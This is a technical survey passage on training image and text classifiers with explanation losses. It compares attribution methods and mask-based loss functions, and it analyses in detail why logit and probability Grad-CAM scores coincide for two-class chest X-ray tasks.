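This is input × gradient, which takes one backward pass. A bias-free network cannot saturate along a line from zero as the function above does, because that function needed bias terms to level off at 1.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. The share of images with the correct class among the top five predictions fell from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. Input × gradient differed from integrated gradients by 98% on average in the ordinary VGG16 and by 0.4% in the bias-free version.

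Hesse and colleagues then repeated the patient experiment. Their method did better than every other method that used a single gradient computation, including expected gradients with one baseline. Expected gradients needed about 32 baselines to match it and did slightly better with more. A single baseline may therefore be too few for some tasks, even though its errors average out over training. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training with 32 baselines took about 130 times more computing time than training with their method.

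The approach is limited by what a bias-free network can output, which is always zero for a zero input. The baseline must also be zero, so dark pixels tend to receive low scores. Rao and colleagues used a bias-free network whenever they trained with integrated gradients. They also tested B-cos networks, whose structure likewise gives an exact contribution for each pixel.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM usually uses the network's last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids $U_c$, called channels, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient and adds them up:

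$$A = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c\, U_c\Big), \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial U_{c,uv}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The outer ReLU keeps only evidence for the class. The backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so double backpropagation covers only the layers above it. Training with Grad-CAM therefore adds little compute, especially in a deep network.

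The drawback is that the map is coarse and shows where the activations are rather than which pixels caused them. Each cell in a late layer depends on a large patch of the image. In the picture of the coat, a cell over the coat may respond partly to the red square, and the map would still place that response on the coat.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition measures the contribution of a group of inputs, such as all the pixels in a coloured patch. It splits every activation in the network into $\beta$, the part that comes from the group, and $\gamma$, everything else. At the output, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the logit. A weight matrix can act on the two parts separately, but applying a ReLU to each part can give the wrong total. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$, for example, the ReLU of the sum is 1, while the sum of the two ReLUs is 2. Each type of layer therefore needs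 its own rule for dividing its output between $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

Rieger and colleagues built this into a training method called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). After converting the scores with a softmax, they add the loss

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

where $S$ is a group of inputs in example $i$ and $t_{i,S}$ is its target importance, which is zero for a shortcut. Because $\beta$ comes from a forward pass, training needs only ordinary backpropagation. A group's score also includes interactions between its members. In a test where colour was a misleading clue to a digit, Rieger and colleagues set the importance of isolated pixels to zero, so the network had to rely on combinations of pixels, and hence on shape.

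They also trained VGG16 on 21,654 images of skin lesions, where coloured patches were again a shortcut for predicting the benign class. The table gives results on test images without patches. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of malignant predictions that were correct.

| Training | AUC | F1 |
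|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP's gain over leaving out the patch images was small. The gradient penalty's poor result is also weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced a small batch and a low learning rate and prevented a wide search for better settings.

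Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP is much faster and uses much less memory than training with gradient-based explanations, and that expected gradients was too slow to test on the skin images. Erion and colleagues dispute this, attributing CDEP's speed to freezing the early layers of VGG16 and computing their outputs once in advance. When they trained the whole network, CDEP was slower and used more memory than both expected gradients and Ross and colleagues' penalty. CDEP could process only four images at a time on their graphics card.

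Both accounts can be right about their own set-ups. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP is probably more efficient when a developer penalises a few groups of inputs and retrains only part of the network. Scoring every pixel separately with CDEP would take one forward pass per pixel, which is impractical.

### Attention weights and attention rollout

Transformers, the usual networks for text, hold one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). In each layer, attention weights determine how much of every other token's vector goes into a given token's new vector. A classifier often computes its prediction from a special token added to the text. Top-layer attention uses that token's weights in the last layer, averaged over the layer's $H$ parallel sets of weights, known as heads:

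$$a_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(L,h)}_{\text{cls},\,i}$$

The forward pass already produces these numbers, so the map takes almost no extra computation. But by the last layer, a token's vector may hold information from many other tokens.

Attention rollout follows this mixing through all the layers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, because every token also keeps its own vector, and multiplies the results:

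$$R = \tilde A^{(L)}\,\tilde A^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I$$

The scores are the special token's row of $R$. Computing them adds a series of matrix products but requires no second derivatives of the network.

Suppose a two-layer model classifies film reviews and uses a director's name as a shortcut. In the first layer, the word "moving" attends entirely to the name, while the other tokens attend to themselves. In the second layer, the special token attends entirely to "moving". Top-layer attention gives "moving" a score of 1 and the name 0, which matches a human rationale perfectly. Rollout gives "moving" and the name 0.25 each and leaves 0.5 on the special token, so a loss on rollout would penalise using the name.

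### Local and global methods

Ferreira and colleagues call a method local if it depends on a single layer, as top-layer attention does, and global if it follows information through the whole network, as rollout does. A loss on rollout acts on the attention weights in every layer, because the derivative of rollout at each layer includes a term for the rollout of the layer below. A loss on top-layer attention can also change the lower layers, but it does not constrain how they mix tokens, and Ferreira and colleagues found that models exploit this.

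Elsewhere, "local explanation" often means an explanation of one prediction, and every method here is local in that sense. A global method can also be incomplete. Rollout covers all the layers but uses only their attention weights, and the input gradient takes every operation into account but is computed at only one point.

| Method | Extra work to compute the map | What the map covers |
|---|---|---|
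| Input gradient, input × gradient | One backward pass | All layers, at one input |
| Integrated gradients | About 20–300 gradient computations, or one without biases | All layers, from a baseline to the input |
| Expected gradients | One or more gradient computations | All layers, from other training examples to the input |
| Grad-CAM | Backward pass to one layer | One layer's activations and the layers above |
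| Contextual decomposition | A split forward pass for each group | All layers, for the chosen group |
| Top-layer attention | Almost none | Attention weights in the last layer |
| Attention rollout | Matrix products | Attention weights in all layers |

### Six methods on shared benchmarks

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods of explanatory interactive learning. They trained the same small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and on a version with pictures of clothing, Decoy FashionMNIST. They also trained VGG16 on skin lesions and tested it on images without coloured patches. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs and training time on Decoy MNIST.

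| Method | Attribution method | Use of the annotation | Decoy MNIST | Decoy FashionMNIST | Skin lesions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 |
| RRR | Input gradient | Penalty on shortcut | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Penalty on shortcut | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 |
| RBR | Influence function and input gradient | Penalty on shortcut | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 |
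| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Penalty on shortcut | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | Match to object mask | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 |
| CE | LIME | Altered training images | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 |

RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) is Ross and colleagues' penalty. RBR (Right for Better Reasons) uses an influence function, which estimates how changing a training example would change the model and requires further second derivatives. CE (counterexamples) adds copies of the training images with the shortcut randomised, so it has no explanation loss.

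RRR, RRR-G and RBR apply the same squared penalty to the same masks, so comparing them is the best test of the attribution method. On Decoy FashionMNIST, replacing the input gradient with Grad-CAM lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Grad-CAM's coarse map may be one reason. If each pooling layer halves the grid, the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 cells, each of which depends on 14 × 14 pixels. Cells just outside the masked corner can then respond to the decoy with little penalty.

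Even in this comparison, the methods differ in more than attribution. RRR-G rescales its map and RRR does not, and the weight $\lambda$ on Decoy FashionMNIST was 1 for RRR-G, 100 for RRR and 1,000,000 for CDEP. Friedrich and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ values that gave the best test accuracy, so the scores for all methods with an explanation loss are somewhat optimistic.

RRR-G and HINT both use Grad-CAM, so the 20-point gap in their accuracy on Decoy FashionMNIST must come from other differences between them. RRR-G penalises attribution on the decoy, while HINT trains the attribution map to match a mask of the object. When Friedrich and colleagues gave HINT only half of each object mask, its accuracy was 21 points higher than the unguided network's, whereas full masks gave no gain. HINT's failure with full masks may therefore not be a general fault of matching the object.

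CDEP differs from RRR in both its attribution method and its comparison function, and most of its improvement on Decoy MNIST did not depend on what the annotation marked. With masks that marked neither the decoy nor the digit, CDEP still improved accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 points with correct masks. RRR gained only 3.3 points from the uninformative masks, and RBR lost 22.1.

No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, although the maps changed a great deal. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the shortcut region each map highlighted. RRR-G reduced this from 35.2% to 0.9% on Grad-CAM maps, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% on LIME maps. On Decoy FashionMNIST, by contrast, RRR brought accuracy up to the level of a network trained without decoys, yet LIME maps still highlighted 27.4% of the decoy area. The choice of attribution method therefore affects how success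 is measured as well as how the model is trained.

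## Explaining logits or probabilities: an ablation against plain cross-entropy

Grad-CAM can explain any score a network computes, so a developer has to choose one. In *Explanation-Aware Learning* (May 2026), Faruqui and Dubey compared seven scores and found that those built from logits gave better-placed maps than those built from probabilities. They suggest this is because probabilities saturate. But their classifiers have only two classes, and with two classes the choice between logits and probabilities should, mathematically, make no difference.

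### Seven scores, one penalty

VinDr-CXR is a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities. Faruqui and Dubey made seven yes-or-no tasks from it: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), lung opacity, aortic enlargement, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation and pleural thickening. Each task had roughly 1,000 to 3,000 X-rays showing the disease and as many without it.

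For each task they fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a pretrained convolutional network, for 60 passes through the training data. The network outputs a logit $z_0$ for "no disease" and a logit $z_1$ for "disease", and the softmax function converts these into probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$. The seven scores are

$$z_1,\quad z_1-z_0,\quad |z_1-z_0|,\quad (z_1-z_0)^2,\quad p_1-p_0,\quad |p_1-p_0|,\quad (p_1-p_0)^2$$

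Faruqui and Dubey call these seven loss formulations, but the penalty that compares the map with the boxes is always the same. For each X-ray with the disease, they compute the Grad-CAM map of the chosen score and apply min-max normalisation, which subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by its range. They then set the top half of the cells to 1 and the rest to 0. With $\hat H^+$ for this thresholded map and $M$ for the mask of the boxes, the loss is the share of the retained cells that lie outside the boxes:

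$$L_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{\sum \hat H^+ \odot M}{\sum \hat H^+}$$

The squares in the list therefore apply to the score before Grad-CAM differentiates it. They do not make the penalty quadratic.

The weight on the explanation loss was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The baseline used binary cross-entropy on the labels alone. Training each of the eight objectives, including the baseline, at all four weights for each of seven diseases gave 224 models. The baseline doesn't use the weight, so its 28 models are four repeats for each disease.

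### Accuracy, coverage and precision

Faruqui and Dubey measured the maps in three ways:

- **Top-saliency precision** is the share of the retained cells that lie inside the boxes.
- **All-saliency precision** is the share of the map's total saliency inside the boxes, with no threshold.
- **Annotation coverage** is the share of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels belong to the retained part of the map.

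The baseline had fairly high coverage but poor precision. Its maps spread over much of the image, so they overlapped most boxes without concentrating on any of them. Coverage therefore means little unless precision is also high.

Guidance had little effect on accuracy. In the one training run that Faruqui and Dubey plot, for pleural effusion, the guided model's peak validation accuracy was about 1% lower than the baseline's. Across all guided models, median test accuracy stayed roughly the same as the weight rose from 0.25 to 1. Mean accuracy fell slightly and results varied more, so strong guidance harmed some models.

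As the weight rose, all-saliency precision increased, while top-saliency precision and coverage decreased. Faruqui and Dubey describe a trade-off in which strong guidance concentrates the saliency but misses some of the boxes that the broader maps from weak guidance reach.

The choice of score had little effect on accuracy, except that $(p_1-p_0)^2$ gave lower and less stable results. The choice affected the maps more. The logit differences gave higher precision than the probability differences, and $(z_1-z_0)^2$ was the most consistent on all three measures. The disease logit $z_1$ alone did badly on all three.

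Faruqui and Dubey's tentative explanation is that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so their gradients shrink, while logits still provide a useful gradient. They add that squaring penalises departures from the desired contrast more strongly.

### Why the scores should give the same map

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, $d = z_1 - z_0$. Since $p_1 = \sigma(d)$, the difference $p_1 - p_0$ equals $2\sigma(d) - 1$, which always rises with $d$. For any activation $U$ in the last convolutional layer, the chain rule gives

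$$\frac{\partial (p_1-p_0)}{\partial U} = 2\,p_1p_0\,\frac{\partial (z_1-z_0)}{\partial U}$$

The factor $2p_1p_0$ is positive and is the same for every channel and cell of a given image. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, uses them to weight the activations and removes negative values, and a positive factor passes through all three steps. The probability map is therefore the logit map multiplied by a constant $c$, which normalisation removes:

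$$\frac{cH - \min(cH)}{\max(cH) - \min(cH)} = \frac{H - \min H}{\max H - \min H}$$

If the gap is 6, $p_1$ is 0.9975 and the factor is about 0.0049. A logit map with the values 0, 1, 2 and 4 then becomes a probability map with the values 0, 0.0049, 0.0099 and 0.0197. Both normalise to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The gradient has shrunk about 200-fold, as expected from the saturation argument, but the penalty is the same.

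The training updates are also the same, because the two explanation losses are equal for every setting of the network's weights, so their derivatives with respect to those weights are equal.

The absolute and squared scores work similarly. The table shows the factor by which each score multiplies the map of $z_1 - z_0$ when the network correctly detects the disease.

| Score | Factor | At a gap of 0.2 | At a gap of 6 |
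|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1-z_0$ or its absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(z_1-z_0)^2$ | $2d$ | 0.4 | 12 |
| $p_1-p_0$ or its absolute value | $2p_1p_0$ | 0.50 | 0.0049 |
| $(p_1-p_0)^2$ | $4p_1p_0(p_1-p_0)$ | 0.10 | 0.0098 |

Squaring does strengthen the gradient at large logit gaps, but normalisation removes this effect as well.

When the network misses the disease in an X-ray, $d$ is negative. The absolute and squared scores then reverse the sign of the gradient, so their maps show the evidence for "no disease", and the penalty pushes that evidence into the boxes. The six difference scores therefore define only two objectives, one for the two signed scores and one for the other four. The objectives differ only on these X-rays.

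This argument depends on the normalisation. Ross and colleagues' penalty uses raw gradients, so the choice between probabilities and log probabilities does change the training there.

### The disease logit alone

The predictions do not, however, determine the score $z_1$. Adding the same function of the image to both logits leaves the gap, the probabilities and the task loss unchanged but changes the gradient of $z_1$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks can therefore behave identically around an input and still have very different logit maps. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same point about input gradients.

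Suppose a metal tag in an X-ray raises both logits by 5. The tag does not affect the network's prediction, but the map of $z_1$ may highlight it. A penalty on that map would then push the network to stop responding to the tag. In the map of $z_1 - z_0$, the tag's contributions to the two logits cancel.

Faruqui and Dubey attribute the poor results for $z_1$ to its lack of contrast between the classes, which fits this argument. This finding has the clearest mathematical basis of their findings about the scores.

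### More than two classes

With more than two classes, logits and probabilities can give different maps even after normalisation. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that before negative values are removed, the Grad-CAM map for the probability of class $c$ is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,\big(E_c^{\text{logit}} - E_k^{\text{logit}}\big)$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, so the map is a multiple of a single difference. With more classes, the map combines several differences and gives more weight to more likely alternatives. Cai found that the logit map for "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog also highlighted the dog. The probability map did not, because it subtracted the evidence for "boxer".

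Cai suggests explaining the sum of the logit and the log probability, which keeps some of this contrast and does not vanish when the network is confident. In a two-class network, however, this score's map approaches the map of $z_1$ alone as confidence in the disease grows, so the ambiguity would return.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also favours probabilities for Grad-CAM-type methods, contrary to Faruqui and Dubey's result. But this benchmark and Cai's experiments both evaluate maps of trained networks, so they do not show which score works best in an explanation loss.

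### Possible causes of the reported differences

Faruqui and Dubey's accuracy results already suggest that something other than the score affected them. The scores $|p_1-p_0|$ and $(p_1-p_0)^2$ give the same normalised map for every X-ray, unless $p_1 = p_0$. Yet the first had slightly higher mean accuracy than the logit scores, while the second performed poorly.

One possible cause is a small constant that programmers often add to the normalisation's denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a map is blank. The May paper does not mention such a constant, but Faruqui and Dubey use $10^{-8}$ in their October follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions*. If the logit map's largest value is 1, the probability map shrinks to the size of this constant only when the gap reaches about 19, where $p_0$ is about five in a billion.

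Even then, the constant would not change the loss as printed, because it scales the whole normalised map by one factor and the same cells remain in the top half. It would matter if the code kept cells above a fixed value such as 0.5, because a shrunken map might have no cells above it. The follow-up uses this fixed threshold for top-saliency precision and cites the May study for the measure, so the original code may have used it too.

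Rounding could have a similar effect. In single-precision arithmetic, $p_1$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, and the computed gradient can then be wrong or zero. In Cai's example, a network assigned "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. A network trained for 60 passes on a few thousand X-rays might become this confident on some of them, but Faruqui and Dubey do not report the logit gaps.

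Chance is another possible cause, since Faruqui and Dubey do not mention repeating any guided setting with a different random seed. Such repeats matter particularly for saliency maps. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson et al. compared explanations from identical networks whose training differed only in details such as random seed or data order, and found an average consistency of about 33% on chest X-rays.

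Each score comes from 28 models, so some of this variation should average out. A large, steady gap between the logit and probability scores would therefore suggest that the code is the cause, while a small one could be chance. Faruqui and Dubey show the results only as box plots, with no table of values or significance test, so it is hard to tell which explanation applies. The 28 baseline models could have helped, because the spread among the four for each disease would measure the variation between runs. A more direct test would be to train with $z_1-z_0$ and $p_1-p_0$ from the same seed and compare the normalised maps after the first update, which should match up to rounding error.

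### A loss with no gradient

A more basic problem with the printed loss is that its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Thresholding turns every cell into a 1 or a 0, so lowering a cell's saliency from 0.80 to 0.79 usually leaves the loss unchanged. The loss changes only when a cell crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. Gradient-based training would therefore be unaffected by this loss, and every guided model would train like the baseline.

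The guided models did produce different maps, so the code probably computes something else. It may keep the saliency values of the retained cells instead of replacing them with ones, as the follow-up describes. Lowering a bright cell outside the boxes would then reduce the loss gradually. The code could also use the hard threshold to compute the loss but skip it during backpropagation, a common workaround.

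Keeping the top half of the cells would also limit how far the loss can fall. If the boxes cover 10% of the map, at most a fifth of the retained cells can lie inside them, so the loss cannot go below 0.8, even for a map that is brightest exactly where the radiologists drew the boxes.

The effect of the weight is also puzzling. The printed loss equals one minus top-saliency precision, so a larger weight should raise that precision, at least on the training images, but precision on the test images fell. Overfitting could explain the drop, or a few failed models could have lowered the average. Faruqui and Dubey's explanation, that weaker guidance leaves broader maps, does not fit the printed threshold, which normally keeps half of the cells however broad the map is. It fits a fixed threshold of 0.5 better, because a concentrated map has fewer cells above that value and so reaches fewer boxes.

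### What holds up, and the later versions

The comparison between guided and unguided models does not depend on which score is best. On these X-rays, an explanation loss moved Grad-CAM saliency towards the radiologists' boxes with little loss of median accuracy. *Learning With Explanations* (Faruqui, 2026), a master's thesis that extends the work, reports a roughly three- to sevenfold improvement in localisation for two-class tasks. The trade-off between coverage and precision is less certain, because it depends on how the code applied the threshold.

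Faruqui and Dubey say the better-placed maps have greater "spatial faithfulness", but their measures compare maps with boxes and so assess plausibility. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues for reporting plausibility and faithfulness separately. It uses brain scans from a dataset with a known bias that lets a network classify tumours using information outside them. On such data, neither high accuracy nor a well-placed map shows that the network relies on the tumour.

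Neither of Faruqui and Dubey's papers links to code, so readers cannot check which threshold or normalisation the May study used. The October follow-up does not repeat the comparison of scores and uses only the logit for each abnormality. This looks like the score that did worst in May, but in the follow-up each abnormality has a single logit $z$ and probability $\sigma(z)$. The logit therefore determines the prediction by itself, as $z_1-z_0$ does in a two-class softmax network, and there is no second logit to which the same arbitrary function could be added.

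In these networks, top-saliency precision rose with guidance. For ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, precision increased from 0.057 without guidance to 0.594 at a guidance weight of 1. Coverage also increased slightly, from 0.539 to 0.548.

Much of the improvement came at the smallest weight tested, 0.1. For the convolutional network EfficientNet-B1, this weight raised all-saliency precision from 0.140 to 0.553, and larger weights raised it to 0.625. But for ViT-B/32, a transformer that uses larger patches, all-saliency precision peaked at 0.552 and then fell to 0.403 at a weight of 1. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

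## Loss functions that compare an attribution map with an image mask

After choosing the attribution method and the output score, the developer has to choose the comparison function $D$. Rao and colleagues tested four such functions. They took three from earlier work and built the fourth, the Energy loss, from a score that other researchers had used to evaluate attribution methods.

### Four losses on a four-cell map

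Let $M_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat A_i$ be the pixel's attribution divided by the largest attribution in the map. With $N$ pixels, the losses are

$$L_{1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|M_i - \hat A_i\big| \qquad\qquad L_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log \hat A_i$$

$$L_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_i (1-M_i)\,\hat A_i^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_i M_i \hat A_i}{\sum_i \hat A_i}$$

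The L1 loss averages the absolute difference between the map and the mask. GRADIA, a method from *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), used this loss. Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE) comes from HAICS, a 2021 system in which people correct attribution maps by scribbling on them. RRR* generalises Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to any attribution method and applies it to a normalised map. The Energy loss is the negative of the energy-based pointing game (EPG) score, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask.

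Suppose a picture has four cells. The first two show a coat, the third a red square and the fourth plain background. The mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the normalised attribution map is (1, 0.2, 0.5, 0). The table gives each loss for this map and for the same map with the attribution on the square reduced to zero.

| Loss | Demand inside the mask | Demand outside the mask | With the square | Without it |
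|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Every cell at 1 | Every cell at 0 | 0.325 | 0.2 |
| PPCE | Every cell at 1 | None | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| RRR* | None | Every cell at 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Energy | A larger share of the total, in any arrangement | A smaller share of the total | −0.706 | −1 |

L1 averages the four errors, 0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. PPCE averages −log 1 and −log 0.2 over the two coat cells. RRR* squares the attribution of 0.5 on the square. The Energy loss divides the attribution inside the mask, 1.2, by the total attribution, 1.7.

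L1, PPCE and the Energy loss use only positive attributions. RRR* squares the signed values, so it is the only one of the four that also penalises negative attributions (evidence against the class) outside the mask.

If $S$ is the total attribution, the derivative of the Energy loss with respect to a cell's attribution is $-(1-\text{EPG})/S$ for every cell inside the mask and $\text{EPG}/S$ for every cell outside. In the example, this is −0.17 for both coat cells and +0.42 for the square. The loss therefore does not depend on which part of the coat the network uses.

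In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey define the loss as one minus the same share, counting only cells with a normalised value of at least 0.5. This loss is 0.333 on the example map. If the square's value fell from 0.5 to 0.49, the loss would drop to zero, even though the square would still hold 29% of the attribution. Faruqui and Dubey also average the loss within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that common findings do not dominate.

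### The missing half of cross-entropy

Full binary cross-entropy (BCE) also adds $-\log(1-\hat A_i)$ for each cell outside the mask. The red square contributes −log 0.5, or 0.693. Averaged over all four cells, the loss is 0.576 with the square and 0.402 without it, so full BCE penalises the shortcut.

*RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes the HAICS loss as BCE against both positive and negative labels. If that is right, Rao and colleagues' formula covers only part of the original method, and their weak results for PPCE are not evidence against full BCE.

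Full BCE needs some care with small masks. If a box covers 5% of the cells, the cells outside it supply 95% of the average. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, therefore average the two halves separately and weight them equally:

$$L_{\text{BBCE}} = -\frac12\Big[\underset{M_i=1}{\text{mean}}\,\log \hat A_i \;+\; \underset{M_i=0}{\text{mean}}\,\log(1-\hat A_i)\Big]$$

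Logarithms can also make these losses infinite. This happens to PPCE if any cell inside the mask has zero attribution, and to full BCE if a cell outside the mask has the value 1. After division by the maximum, the brightest cell always has the value 1, so full BCE is infinite whenever that cell lies outside the mask. Programmers usually avoid this by clipping the values to a range that starts slightly above 0 and ends slightly below 1.

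In *“Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations” – A Reproducibility Study*, Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) ran Rao and colleagues' code with PPCE, and the loss became undefined during training. They do not give a cause, but one possibility is a cell with no attribution and no mask, like the fourth in the example. For such a cell, code that follows the formula literally multiplies 0 by log 0, which is undefined in computer arithmetic.

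### Pressure towards uniform maps

L1 and PPCE reach their minimum only when every cell inside the mask is as bright as the brightest one, so they push the map towards a uniform block in the shape of the mask. If the network recognises the coat by its collar alone and the map is (1, 0, 0, 0), RRR* and the Energy loss are at their best possible values, 0 and −1. The L1 loss is 0.25 and PPCE is infinite, even though the network does not use the square.

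L1 does more harm when the mask is a box, because it then rewards attribution on the floor between a chair's legs as much as on the chair. For the test images that had segmentation masks, which trace an object's outline, Rao and colleagues computed the share of attribution inside each box that fell on the object. This share was higher with the Energy loss than with L1 in every configuration they compared.

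A developer who has precise outlines and wants maps that cover whole objects may still prefer L1. The choice also depends on whether it is acceptable for the network to rely on only part of an object. The Energy loss does not penalize a network that relies only on the collar, but such a network may fail when a scarf covers the collar.

Some researchers use the squared difference instead of the absolute one. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) treats the squared error between a human map and a class activation map (the family that includes Grad-CAM) as the traditional form of the loss. The GRADIA study preferred the absolute difference because it was more robust to annotators' mistakes, especially near the edges of a mask, but the study gives no figures for this. Squaring does give such mistakes more weight. One mislabelled border cell with an error of 1 counts as much as ten cells with errors of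 0.1 under the absolute difference, but ten times as much under the squared one.

### Dividing by the maximum

The original gradient penalty falls when a network shrinks all its gradients, even if it relies on the shortcut as much as before. Dividing the map by its maximum prevents this. The raw maps (10, 2, 5, 0) and (0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0) both normalise to (1, 0.2, 0.5, 0), so every loss has the same value for both. The Energy loss is a ratio, so rescaling the map doesn't change it even without normalisation.

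The division also makes each cell's normalised value depend on the brightest cell. If the attribution on the first coat cell doubles and nothing else changes, the normalised map becomes (1, 0.1, 0.25, 0). RRR* falls by 75%, from 0.25 to 0.0625, although the raw attribution on the square is the same. A network can therefore greatly reduce the penalty by creating one very bright spot on the object. PPCE instead rises from 0.805 to 1.151, because the second coat cell is now dimmer relative to the first.

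RRR* behaves worst when the shortcut has the highest value in the raw attribution map, as the square does in (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The table shows what happens when the network starts to rely on the square a little less.

| Attribution on the square | L1 | PPCE | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.693 | 1.25 | −0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.594 | 0.470 | 1.39 | −0.435 |

The other three losses improve, but RRR* gets worse. The square's normalised value stays at 1 as long as it is the maximum, while dimming it raises the normalised value of the other background cell. Gradient descent on this formula would therefore strengthen the response to the square. The problem disappears if the code treats the maximum as a constant during backpropagation, but the printed formula doesn't specify whether it does.

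By contrast, the square has no effect on PPCE in the earlier example, but here it affects PPCE indirectly by setting the scale for the coat cells.

GRADIA uses min-max normalisation. On a Grad-CAM map this usually gives the same result as dividing by the maximum, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and the minimum is therefore usually zero. Liang and colleagues pass each cell through a sigmoid function when they apply BCE to a class activation map. Each cell's value then doesn't depend on the brightest cell, but the loss again depends on the overall scale of the map.

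### How Rao and colleagues compared the losses

Rao and colleagues used two collections of everyday photographs in which one image can contain several kinds of object. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 20 kinds and about 2,500 training images, and MS COCO 2014 has 80 kinds and about 74,000. The networks were mainly versions of ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet. They first fine-tuned the networks on labels alone, then continued with an explanation loss, for 50 passes through VOC or 10 through COCO.

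Rao and colleagues used input × gradient for the ordinary ResNet-50, integrated gradients for a bias-free version, and built-in contribution maps for a B-cos version. They computed these attribution maps for the input pixels or the output of the last convolutional layer, and in some experiments for layers in between.

Grad-CAM at the last layer gave almost the same results as the other methods. In a ResNet-50, that layer feeds an average over positions and then a linear classifier, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. Grad-CAM then equals input × gradient summed over channels, except that it sets negative values to zero.

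F1 measures how well each model predicts labels, while EPG and intersection over union (IoU) evaluate its maps. For IoU, a threshold chosen on held-out data converts the map into a binary mask. IoU is the area where this mask and the box overlap, divided by the area they cover together.

Because guidance can improve one measure at the expense of another, Rao and colleagues kept several models for each loss instead of a single best one. They trained every configuration with three values of $\lambda$ and scored every saved version of the model on validation images. They discarded a version if another was at least as good on F1, EPG and IoU and better on at least one of them. The remaining versions, which they call Pareto-dominant, form a curve of possible trade-offs on the test images. A loss whose curve lies entirely above another's is the better choice, however the developer weighs accuracy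 against localisation.

This method also reduces the problem that the same $\lambda$ has different effects with different losses. RRR* sums over pixels while L1 averages over them, so the largest weight tested was 0.00005 for RRR* and 0.01 for L1. Testing three values per loss may still miss the best setting for some losses.

### Results on VOC and COCO

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for all three types of network, at both layers and on both datasets. It also did so on VOC for two other B-cos architectures, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. L1 gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1, with few exceptions. PPCE had only a minor effect on the maps.

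Each loss won on a measure that closely matches its own formula. The Energy loss is the negative of EPG, and L1 rewards a map that fills the box, as IoU does. The gains carry over to new images with a modest drop in F1, but the results do not show which loss makes a network use better evidence.

The attribution method mattered most at the input, where a B-cos network guided with the Energy loss reached an EPG of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%. The bias-free network's best EPG was 62.3% and the ordinary network's was 55.8%, each with an F1 of about 69%. IoU at the input clearly improved only for the B-cos networks, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the other networks' maps were too noisy to optimise.

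At the last convolutional layer, all three network types improved on both EPG and IoU. For the B-cos network, guiding a middle layer made training 1.7 times faster and improved the input-level maps about as much as guiding the input.

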